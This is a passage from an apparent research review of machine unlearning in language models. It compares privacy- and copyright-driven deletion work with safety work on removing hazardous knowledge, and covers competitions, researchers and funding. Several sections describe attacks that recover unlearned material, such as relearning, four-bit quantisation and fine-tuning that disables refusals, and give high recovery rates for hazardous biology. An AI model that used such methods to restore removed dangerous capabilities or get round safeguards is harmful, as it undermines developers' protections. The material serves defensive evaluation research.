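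| Material | How the model learned it | Recovery test and method | Original | Unlearned | Recovered | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts (TOFU) | Fine-tuning | Relearning, NPO (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | 26.7 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 22% |
| News, facts (MUSE) | Fine-tuning | Relearning, NPO (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | 63.7 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 39% |
| News, wording (MUSE) | Fine-tuning | Relearning, NPO (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | 56.3 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 74% |
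| News and novels (MUSE) | Fine-tuning | Four-bit storage, average (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 | 21 | 83 | 78% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Pretraining | Held-out relearning, RMU (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Pretraining | 10 examples, RMU (Łucki and colleagues) | 64.4 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |

Hazardous knowledge seems to be the easiest to recover and personal facts the hardest, but the purpose of the unlearning is probably not the reason. Deeb and Roger recovered the dates of historical events, which are of no use to an attacker, about as fully as the biology in WMDP. The birthdays that were hard to recover were personal data, but they were also the only facts in the study that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that benchmarks built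 this way overstate how robust unlearning is. They tested only one such set of facts, and the fine-tuned books in MUSE were easily recovered by quantisation, so fine-tuned knowledge is not always hard to recover.

Hu, Tian and colleagues recovered postcodes, which suggests that private facts are not inherently safe from recovery. A direct test would apply the held-out design to both WMDP and the birth dates of real people that a model learned in pretraining. It could start with the 200 famous people in RWKU.

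The same amount of recovery is also a bigger problem for some purposes than for others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* ranks three levels of forgetting. It considers suppressing the output enough for copyrighted text, but calls for weakening the internal representation for memorised personal data. For hazardous knowledge it calls for true forgetting, which it equates with a model retrained without the data. Suppression seems too weak for copyrighted text if a company releases the parameters or compresses the model, since a few steps of training or a change of storage format can bring the copied passages back.

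### Does an honest provider need to care?

A company that runs its own chat service might argue that relearning tests matter only to open-weight developers and safety teams. Outsiders cannot retrain its model, users see only the answers, and the company wants to comply with deletion requests and has no reason to recover the data. Even for safety, Deeb and Roger concede that making information hard enough to reach could in principle be sufficient. They prefer to test whether the information has been removed because nobody can try every possible jailbreak, so developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach.

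Quantisation is the strongest evidence that deleted knowledge can return without a deliberate attack, because a company that compresses its own model to save money can restore what it deleted. Routine fine-tuning can have the same effect. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues in which training on ordinary, unrelated tasks accidentally undid unlearning. Companies regularly update their models or let customers adapt them.

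A careful company can deal with compression by running its deletion test on the compressed model before release. Updates are harder because the company would have to repeat the test after each one. To test whether a model still knows a woman's address, somebody has to keep the address, which is awkward when she has asked for it to be deleted. A method that survives relearning would let the company test once and then delete its copy, so robustness is also useful to an honest provider, though less so than to a developer who publishes the weights.

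## Who does, judges and pays for the research

Whether methods spread between compliance and safety researchers depends partly on how much contact the two groups have. Competitions, workshops, author lists and grants give some evidence of that contact. The competitions have mostly concerned deletion and copyright, but some of the people who run them also write about hazardous knowledge.

### Two competitions about deletion

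A team led by Google researchers ran the first competition on unlearning as part of the 2023 NeurIPS conference. *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (Pedregosa and Triantafillou, 2023) describes the task, in which a company has trained a model to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask the company to delete their pictures. In their abstract (NeurIPS, 2023), the organisers justified the competition by the right to be forgotten. Pedregosa and Triantafillou mentioned other uses, such as removing mislabelled, outdated or manipulated data, but did not mention removing knowledge of weapons.

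Entrants competed on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 11 September to 30 November. They came from 72 countries, formed 1,121 teams and made 1,923 submissions, according to Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*

The scoring followed the definition of data removal closely. The organisers ran each algorithm 512 times on one original model, and they trained 512 models from scratch without the deleted pictures. For each deleted picture, they recorded the probability that every model gave to the correct age group. They then searched for the rule, made of one or two cut-off points, that best told the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that the rule mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The estimate of ε for that picture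 is

ε = max{ log[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR] }

Suppose FPR is 10%, FNR is 20% and δ is too small to matter. The two logarithms are 1.50 and 2.08, so ε is 2.08. The points for a picture halve with every increase of 0.5 in ε, so this picture earns a sixteenth as many as one with an ε below 0.5. The organisers averaged the points over all deleted pictures. They then multiplied the average by two ratios of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, one for the remaining training pictures and one for test pictures. They rejected any algorithm that took more than about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

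Liu reports that the winner scored about 0.12, gradient ascent about 0.06, and the retrained models about 0.19. Even the retrained models, which are the ideal result, scored low, presumably because a search over many rules will find some chance difference between two sets of 512 models.

Most of the leading entries first damaged the model by resetting some layers, adding noise or deleting parameters, and then repaired it by training on the remaining pictures. One entry deleted 99% of the parameters. Its model was the best at forgetting but also lost the most points for accuracy.

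Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues later compared seven of the top eight entries with existing methods (they could not reproduce the fifth-place entry). Several entries beat the existing methods, though the researchers point out that entrants had tuned their methods to this score. On a second dataset, with little retuning, only some entries kept their lead.

The amount of computing this kind of judging takes is a problem. The most careful version uses 1,024 fresh original models and 1,024 fresh retrained ones per measurement. Repeating it 20 times to see how much the score varies would take 20,480 of each. The version that needs the least computing, which the competition used, underestimated one of the leading entries. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning is pointless if checking it takes much more computing than retraining. A company might test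 a method once and then trust it with later requests, but the researchers first want strong evidence that the method's performance does not change unexpectedly on new data.

Nobody could judge a large language model this way, so the next competition did not use retrained models. It was part of SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, and most of its organisers worked at Amazon. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) give copyright and the right to be forgotten as the reasons for the competition.

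They trained language models with one billion and seven billion parameters to memorise 1,387 documents. A language model wrote 393 of these as short stories and 405 as biographies of invented people. The invented biographies included phone numbers, home addresses and Social Security numbers from a range that the US government does not assign. The other 589 documents were real biographies from Wikipedia. The same data make up LUME, one of the benchmarks that Dorna and colleagues list.

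Entrants submitted code, which the organisers ran on documents the entrants had never seen. If the organisers had released those documents, an entrant could have scored highly by training a model on the retain set alone.

Ramakrishna and colleagues received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams, or 26 by one team's count. The final score was the average of three numbers. The first combined 12 measures of how much the model recalled of the forgotten and retained documents. The second was 1 − 2·|AUC − 0.5| for a membership test. This score is 1 when the test does no better than guessing. The third was accuracy on MMLU. For the larger model, the leading teams and one disqualified team scored as follows.

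| Team | Method | Forgetting and retention | Membership test | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | Gradient difference on small added sets of parameters | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | Merges two unlearned models | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | Random labels, then alternating ascent and ordinary training | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | Adaptive RMU on three layers | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
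| SHA256 (disqualified) | Gradient difference on the first five layers | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

SHA256 had the highest total but was disqualified because its model scored below the organisers' minimum of 0.371 on MMLU, three-quarters of the original model's score. The winner's model met the minimum, but it also lost about five points of accuracy and reportedly produced garbage in response to some prompts.

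The winning team worked through the forget set in small portions, mixing each with a larger sample of the retain set. It kept the original parameters fixed and trained only the small sets of parameters it had added, which used less computing and left time for more rounds.

ZJUKLAB's score of 0.048 on the membership test means an AUC of about 0.02 or 0.98, so the test could still pick out the forgotten documents almost perfectly. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that membership tests and word overlap are not enough to show that unlearning has succeeded.

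The fourth-placed team used a variant of RMU, a safety method. Its model kept more general ability than those of the other leading teams but lost too much of what it had learned from the documents. It forgot every record of invented people that it was supposed to forget, but it could answer only 17% of the questions about the people it was supposed to remember. Shkabrii and colleagues found the same weakness in RMU when they tested it on their own set of invented people.

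### No contest for hazardous knowledge

Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that a future contest could ask entrants to remove a whole ability, such as coding in a particular language. No public competition of 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked entrants to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model. None of the 18 competitions that NeurIPS (2025) accepted was about unlearning, and none of the 16 titles that NeurIPS (2026) announced mentions it.

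The contest most like a safety test was probably one on image generators, which ran alongside the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025 (U&Me Workshop, *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop*, 2025). The organisers asked entrants to remove a concept from a text-to-image model, then checked whether adversarial prompts could bring it back and whether the model could still draw closely related things. The other two contests did not include an attacker who tries to recover the material. The Genμ organisers describe their aim as models that are "safe and compliant with regulations". Another conference, ECCV, scheduled a further edition for September 2026 (ECCV, *The 3rd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)*, 2026).

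Entrants in a 2026 contest on space debris had to undo the effect of poisoned data on object-detection models, which is a security problem. EASi (2026), the meeting where the organisers planned to announce the winners, lists the organisers as the company KP Labs, a centre at Warsaw University of Technology and the European Space Operations Centre. Polluted training data was also Cao and Yang's second motive for unlearning.

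The organisers of a contest on hazardous knowledge would not want to send documents about pathogens to many teams. They could instead use SemEval's arrangement, in which entrants submit code and the organisers run it on documents that they keep private. A second group of entrants, whom the organisers had vetted, could then try to recover the knowledge, each with the same limit on fine-tuning. The score would be how much the best attacker recovered, so the organisers would not need hundreds of retrained models.

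### Workshops that bring the two sides together

Workshops are less divided than competitions. The ICML 2025 workshop on generative AI invited papers on copyrighted data, personal information and hazardous knowledge. Three of its eight organisers worked at the Center for AI Safety, and another at Google DeepMind. The speakers and panellists included Eleni Triantafillou, the lawyer Amy Cyphert, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, and A. Feder Cooper, a sceptic about unlearning.

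*STMUS 2025* (2025), a workshop at the European computer security conference ESORICS, asked for work on complying with privacy law and removing undesired knowledge. The organisers of CVPR's *Machine Unlearning for Vision (MUV)* (2026) cited European and Californian privacy law, copyright, and the safe generation of images and video. Eleni Triantafillou and Sijia Liu spoke at both MUV and the ICML workshop.

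Other workshops have stayed closer to privacy. Savelli (2026), in the call for papers *CFP*, invited work for a September workshop on "machine unlearning and privacy preservation". The workshop covers unlearning in language models generally, so people working on dangerous knowledge could send papers, but the organisers didn't mention their subject. ACM/IEEE SEC's *FederatedEdge 2026* (2026) was also mainly concerned with privacy, in models that many devices train together without sending their raw data to one place.

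### People who work on both

Eleni Triantafillou is the clearest case of a researcher who works on unlearning for both legal compliance and AI safety. She helped to run the face-image competition, co-wrote the paper that introduced SCRUB, and was the first author of the 2026 position paper on "untraining", which covers deletion requests and dangerous knowledge. She also worked with Siddiqui, Weller and others on *From Dormant to Deleted*, a study of relearning, the attack that most worries safety researchers. After image classifiers in the study were made to forget particular pictures, their accuracy on those pictures was about 50%, but fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone brought it back to nearly 100%. Her co-authors on the study included Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, who also helped to organise the competition, and David Krueger, who also co-wrote the open-problems paper by Barez and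 colleagues.

Other organisers of the competition have moved in the same direction. Peter Triantafillou later studied how unlearning changes models internally, using WMDP as well as TOFU. Meghdad Kurmanji, who worked on SCRUB with Eleni and Peter Triantafillou, later wrote about the EU's AI Act with Marino and Lane.

Yangsibo Huang co-wrote MUSE, which tests for what a data owner would want. She also worked with Łucki and Wei to recover hazardous knowledge from unlearned models. Sijia Liu co-wrote SalUn, one of the methods that Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues compared with the competition entries. Liu also co-wrote the survey of unlearning in language models from which OpenUnlearning took its definition of unlearning.

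The open-problems paper by Barez and colleagues has 19 authors from several groups, eight of whom list the University of Oxford. Three of the 19, Ameya Prabhu, Amartya Sanyal and Philip Torr, had written with Goel about adversarial tests of unlearning in 2022 and about corrective unlearning in 2024. So the paper that most firmly separates privacy from capability control is partly the work of people who had studied unlearning before safety researchers took it up.

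Barez and colleagues list two government institutes among their affiliations. Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal list the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and Gal also lists Oxford. Luke Ong and Kwok-Yan Lam share an entry that names both Nanyang Technological University and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, so it isn't clear which of them worked for the institute.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, also connects the two fields, but it started from AI safety. Several of its staff worked on WMDP and RMU, which gave safety researchers their main benchmark and one of their main methods. Through its part in the ICML workshop, it then shared responsibility for choosing papers on copyright and personal data as well.

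These names show that prominent researchers in the two fields know each other's work. The names are weak evidence about everyone else, since a few people can go to every workshop while a much larger number never read the other field's papers.

### Who pays

Only one grant has an amount stated by the funder. Manifund's page *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* describes a project by Alex Pan and Nat Li, two of the researchers who later published WMDP. Manifund is a philanthropic platform that gives selected people, called regrantors, money to distribute. Pan and Li asked for $280,000 to pay the consultants and contractors who would collect the data. Manifund approved $190,000 because that was all the regrantors had left.

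The page does not name WMDP, but the plan it describes matches that benchmark. Pan and Li planned to write questions about knowledge that comes just before the dangerous part, so that the questions would be safe to publish, and then to develop ways to remove that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of WMDP's data and questions at more than $200,000, so this grant may have covered most of it.

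Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended the grant, approved the budget and disclosed that he would advise the project. His reasons included the risk that a malicious person might use a model to do great harm. They also included timing, because the 2023 US executive order had told NIST, the American standards agency, to help develop standards for powerful models, and he thought research at that moment was much more likely to shape them. His main worry was that the project had many parts and little time.

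There is less evidence about funding for the competitions. toshi_k (2024), a member of one of the top teams in the face-image competition, names Google as the sponsor in the slides *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話*. Google's announcement mentions no prizes or budget, and in their later paper the organisers thank a colleague and the leading teams but name no funder. Savelli credits the European Space Agency with supporting the space-debris contest but gives no sum.

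Affiliations suggest where other money comes from, though they are weaker evidence than a funder's statement. Eight of the 15 people who wrote up the face-image competition list Google DeepMind or Google Research. Seven of the nine who ran the SemEval task list Amazon, and they ran the entrants' code on Amazon's cloud computers. Google and Amazon probably paid for much of this work through salaries and computing. Both train large models on other people's data, so they have an interest in cheap ways to honour deletion requests.

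The two AI safety institutes may have paid for some of the open-problems paper through its authors' salaries, but an author's job title doesn't show that an institute commissioned the work. A university affiliation is even less informative, because the money could come from a science agency, a company or a charity. To compare spending on unlearning for legal compliance and for AI safety, somebody would need to check the acknowledgements in a large sample of papers and ask the funders how much they paid.

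### How many papers serve each purpose

Barez and colleagues write that unlearning research has focused mainly on privacy and data removal, but they don't count papers. Nobody else seems to have published a count by motive, venue or benchmark.

Seven studies from 2026 give a first impression. Five covered both legal compliance and AI safety by testing on WMDP and on at least one of TOFU and MUSE (Ataee and Triantafillou, Batorski and Swoboda, Reisizadeh and colleagues, Rybak and colleagues, and Shkabrii and colleagues). Xiao and colleagues used WMDP and historical dates, so they covered hazardous knowledge but not legal compliance. Yu and colleagues used invented personal records, so they covered only personal data.

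The sample consists of the 2026 studies whose numerical results appear above in the sections on benchmarks, on scores in each setting and on recovery. It is biased because most of these studies are there because they allow a comparison between purposes. The count therefore overstates how often studies test for both purposes, and it can't be used to estimate the share for the whole field. It does show that several groups now treat TOFU and WMDP as parts of the same set of tests, as Dorna and colleagues hoped they would.

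A better count would draw 200 papers at random from each year since 2023, out of all those in a large archive with "unlearning" in the title. Two readers would record the motive each paper gives in its introduction and, separately, the benchmarks it uses. The estimated share for any one purpose in a given year would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true figure. Comparing motives with benchmarks would also show how often researchers cite one purpose and test for another, a habit Yoon and colleagues complain about.

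## Has compliance pressure helped or hindered safety work?

Compliance work may have given safety researchers a ready-made problem and the tools to attack it, or it may have given them habits that suit deletion requests and get in the way elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested either account, and the people who come closest to making these claims are mostly arguing about something else. Counting papers by motive would show where researchers have put their effort, but not whether privacy law and copyright lawsuits changed the course of safety research.

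### What safety researchers borrowed

The argument that compliance pressure helped safety work begins with the order of events. Li and colleagues write that unlearning "originally gained traction as a response to privacy concerns", and Barez and colleagues treat safety as the newer application. Neither group claims that safety research is further along as a result, so that is an inference, though an easy one. By March 2024, when Li and colleagues published WMDP, deletion researchers had already divided data into a forget set and a retain set, defined success as matching a retrained model, and tried gradient ascent on language models.

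The WMDP paper is a good place to check what carried over. Li and colleagues used a forget set and a retain set, and compared their method with three existing ones on the Zephyr model. Guessing scores 25% on the first three tests in the table. MT-Bench grades conversation from 1 to 10.

| Method | Where it came from | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
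| Original model | – | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| LLMU | Work on harmful answers, copyright and false claims | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Work on classifiers | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| SCRUB | Work on classifiers | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| Their own | Representation engineering | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |

The borrowed methods served mainly as baselines. LLMU, the only one of the three designed for language models, left most of the model's biology knowledge in place and reduced its conversation to the lowest possible grade. LLMU also wasn't purely a compliance method. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, presented unlearning as a way to align a model with people's preferences, and copyright was one of their three uses for it. It appealed to them because it needs only examples of bad answers, which are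 cheaper to collect than the good answers that ordinary alignment training requires.

Li and colleagues took the idea for their method from representation engineering, which steers a model by changing its activations. In one version of the paper, where the method is called CUT, they recorded the activations for "You are a novice at" a subject, such as penetration testing, and subtracted those for "You are an expert at" the same subject. They then pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction. RMU uses a random direction instead. NPO came from preference training. So compliance work supplied gradient ascent, which badly damages models, but not the loss functions for RMU and NPO, the two methods that safety papers now use most often as comparisons.

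The two-part set-up did carry over, but safety researchers would probably have reached it without privacy law, since anyone removing one ability from a model has to check that the others still work.

The retrained reference may have been deletion research's more useful contribution to safety work. Li and colleagues didn't use one, but Deeb and Roger used the same idea when they ran a check on a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. They don't credit deletion research for the check, so the connection is a guess.

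### Which habits came with it

Triantafillou and colleagues make the fullest case that compliance pressure has hindered safety work. They write that regulations such as the GDPR motivated most early unlearning research, and that researchers designed most algorithms to remove the influence of given examples. Others then expected those algorithms to remove whole topics. They list questions that this confusion left largely unexplored, including which existing algorithms suit which goal, how much of a topic the forget set must cover, and when developers should search for more examples instead of relying on the algorithm to generalise. The last two questions matter a great deal to anyone removing hazardous knowledge.

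However, they blame the failure to separate two problems, not the law. The claim that legal pressure held safety back goes further, and it requires evidence that safety researchers picked up compliance habits and that these habits hurt their work.

Two of the suspected habits are small forget sets and facts added by fine-tuning. WMDP has neither, and Li and colleagues criticized most unlearning benchmarks in 2024 for using specific samples or artificially chosen deletion sets. The habits are easier to find in papers that propose general methods. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on language models only with invented authors. They listed biological weapons among their concerns, then described the GDPR and California's privacy law as responses to "these concerns", although neither law covers weapons.

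Two years later, *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) still grouped deletion requests with hazardous knowledge because both require a model to "forget designated data". For hazardous knowledge, though, the designated data is only a sample of what the model must forget. In the findings the paper discusses, forgetting conflicted strongly with keeping the remaining data when the target was random training examples or facts about fictitious authors, but only weakly when it was a whole class. If removing a topic resembles removing a class, researchers developing unlearning methods have been working on a difficulty that matters less for safety. But dangerous and legitimate biology overlap, which suggests that the conflict is strong for hazardous knowledge too, so this evidence could support either side.

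Compliance pressure may also have encouraged safety researchers to use scores that reward a model for withholding what it knows. Yoon and colleagues object to such scores, but they trace the problem to researchers who dropped the comparison with a retrained model, which is the standard in compliance work. Safety work can also produce this flaw on its own. Its WMDP benchmark treats a low score as success, so it rewards controlling a model's output. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that prompting alone, with no change to the parameters, lowered WMDP scores about as much as selective synaptic dampening did, though less than RMU.

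Triantafillou and colleagues give membership inference as their main example of a wrong test for safety, but they name no safety paper that relied on it. Li and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to look for hidden answers, ran an automated prompt attack for 2,500 steps, and checked 122 especially sensitive biology questions that they had kept out of the public benchmark. Barez and colleagues list resistance to membership inference in a table of ways to evaluate unlearning, but their text connects it to privacy. RWKU also uses membership inference, but its subject is famous people.

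So there is little published evidence of this harm. Triantafillou and colleagues also suspect that reviewers ask for unsuitable tests, which would take up authors' time but rarely be visible in published papers.

By 2026 some safety papers were drawing mainly on earlier safety papers. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compares its method with NPO and RMU on WMDP, and with RMU alone for its larger models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses a problem far removed from a customer's deletion request, and traces it through RMU and through attempts to make released models hard to tamper with. It proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the model that a developer can remove, because methods that edit shared parameters leave the knowledge open to recovery.

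Only the second account's claim about effort remains. The field's focus on privacy delayed safety work only if the same people would otherwise have worked on safety, and many of them, such as the Amazon staff who ran the SemEval contest, probably wouldn't have. Any delay more likely arose in the mixed papers, where researchers who wanted to remove hazardous knowledge spent their time adjusting loss functions first tested on data about invented authors.

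### What safety research gave back

Borrowing in the other direction is easier to document, because some of the borrowers acknowledge it. In October 2023 Eldan and Russinovich compared checking their Harry Potter model to jailbreaking, the attempt to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. They released the model so that outsiders could attack it. Four months later, Lynch, Guo and colleagues attacked it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). Three of the five researchers listed MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, among their affiliations.

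The model's forgetting held up well on Eldan and Russinovich's own measure. On other tests, Lynch and colleagues could reliably extract more knowledge than a baseline would explain, and the model answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original. Its internal states still represented the knowledge, and it had lost knowledge of related subjects. These results came out a month before WMDP, so safety researchers were stress-testing a copyright method before their own field had a public benchmark.

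The tests then entered common use. By 2025 OpenUnlearning included three of them, and Dorna and colleagues call such tests critical for model owners "in verifying compliance". *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) builds on the finding that harmful knowledge can return to safety-aligned models, and uses the same effect to expose private training data. In 2026 Yoon and colleagues called for deletion research to include recovery tests, with a retrained model as the control.

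Safety researchers did not invent all the tests for unlearning. Barez and colleagues note that early work on unlearning in image models already measured how long a model took to relearn what it had lost. Safety work added the assumption of a motivated attacker, which gave researchers a reason to keep testing after a model passed the first test.

### What developers say they do

If either account matters outside research, it should show in how companies treat the models they release. The available statements mostly describe safeguards other than unlearning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card reports that the company filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially on hazardous biology, using filters first built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets and trained the models to refuse unsafe requests.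 It also describes how an attacker could fine-tune the models to disable some of these refusals, so OpenAI ran a test much like the ones safety researchers use on unlearned models.

According to its *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI also uses filters to reduce the personal information in its training data, and classifiers to keep out harmful or sensitive content. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) describes a policy of refusing requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, with extra emphasis on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI put this policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message.

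Anthropic has tested a classifier that removes text about such weapons before training, and is the only one of the three to explain why it looked for an alternative to unlearning. It writes that removing the information afterwards "can be challenging" because existing methods can struggle to eliminate harmful content without impairing other abilities, citing Deeb and Roger, and Łucki and colleagues. Later research also supports filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times as well as a leading unlearning method.

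A search found no reports that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI had applied unlearning to a deployed model, whether for legal compliance or for safety. But a company can handle a deletion request without publishing anything about it, and other developers may do things differently.

If the result holds more widely, it weakens both accounts. If nobody deploys unlearning, compliance work can't yet have made deployed models safer through it, so any help has been to ideas and tests. Bad habits in the unlearning literature can likewise have done little direct damage to safeguards that rely on filtering and refusal. Someone who thinks compliance pressure distorted the field could reply that the lack of a deployed method is itself the damage, because a field that had concentrated on removing whole topics from the start might have had a usable method by now. Anthropic's stated reason for doubt is that removal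 is technically hard, which is consistent with that reply but also with the simpler view that it would have been hard anyway.

### Why the two are difficult to separate

Much of this happened within about a year. During 2023, writers sued OpenAI and Meta over training data, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The US government also issued its executive order on AI that year. Google researchers ran the face-image competition, and the first papers on removing harmful answers and copyrighted books from language models appeared. TOFU, WMDP and NPO came next, all by April 2024.

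Larger models are a common cause of these events. A model large enough to recite a novel may also be large enough to answer questions about virology, so lawsuits and fears of misuse would have grown together even if neither had affected the other. Counting papers by year can't separate their effects.

Without the GDPR, safety researchers would probably still have developed something like RMU, perhaps under a different name. Yao and colleagues came to unlearning partly from alignment, and *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* discusses it as a tool that developers could apply before, during or after alignment training. Representation engineering offered another route. But Eleni Triantafillou worked on deletion before she wrote about dangerous knowledge, and without researchers like her the safety field might have been smaller, or might have had less confusion to sort out.

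### What would settle it

A study that took every paper that tests on WMDP and recorded separately where its loss, measures and comparison methods came from, with the date and original purpose of each, would be better than counting citations alone. The NPO paper's motives, loss and benchmark, for example, have different origins, and a single link to "privacy research" would hide most of that history. Two readers should do the coding without seeing the results. They should also ask each paper's authors about its influences, since a paper may cite work only out of courtesy or fail to cite work that shaped it.

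In the second part, researchers would pair methods designed for deletion with methods from the same year designed for hazardous knowledge, give each the same number of tuning trials, and compare all of them on both kinds of target. On hazardous knowledge, they would score each method by how much an attacker recovers after held-out relearning, at an equal loss of general ability.

If the deletion methods did worse on hazardous knowledge year after year, and the citation record showed safety researchers continuing to build on them, that would be good evidence that compliance pressure had distorted safety work. If safety papers that borrowed from deletion work did at least as well as those that didn't, the borrowing was harmless or useful. It is also possible that the deletion methods did worse but safety researchers dropped them within months, as Li and colleagues did with their three baselines.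 In that case, the only harm from compliance pressure would be a few extra baseline comparisons in some early papers.
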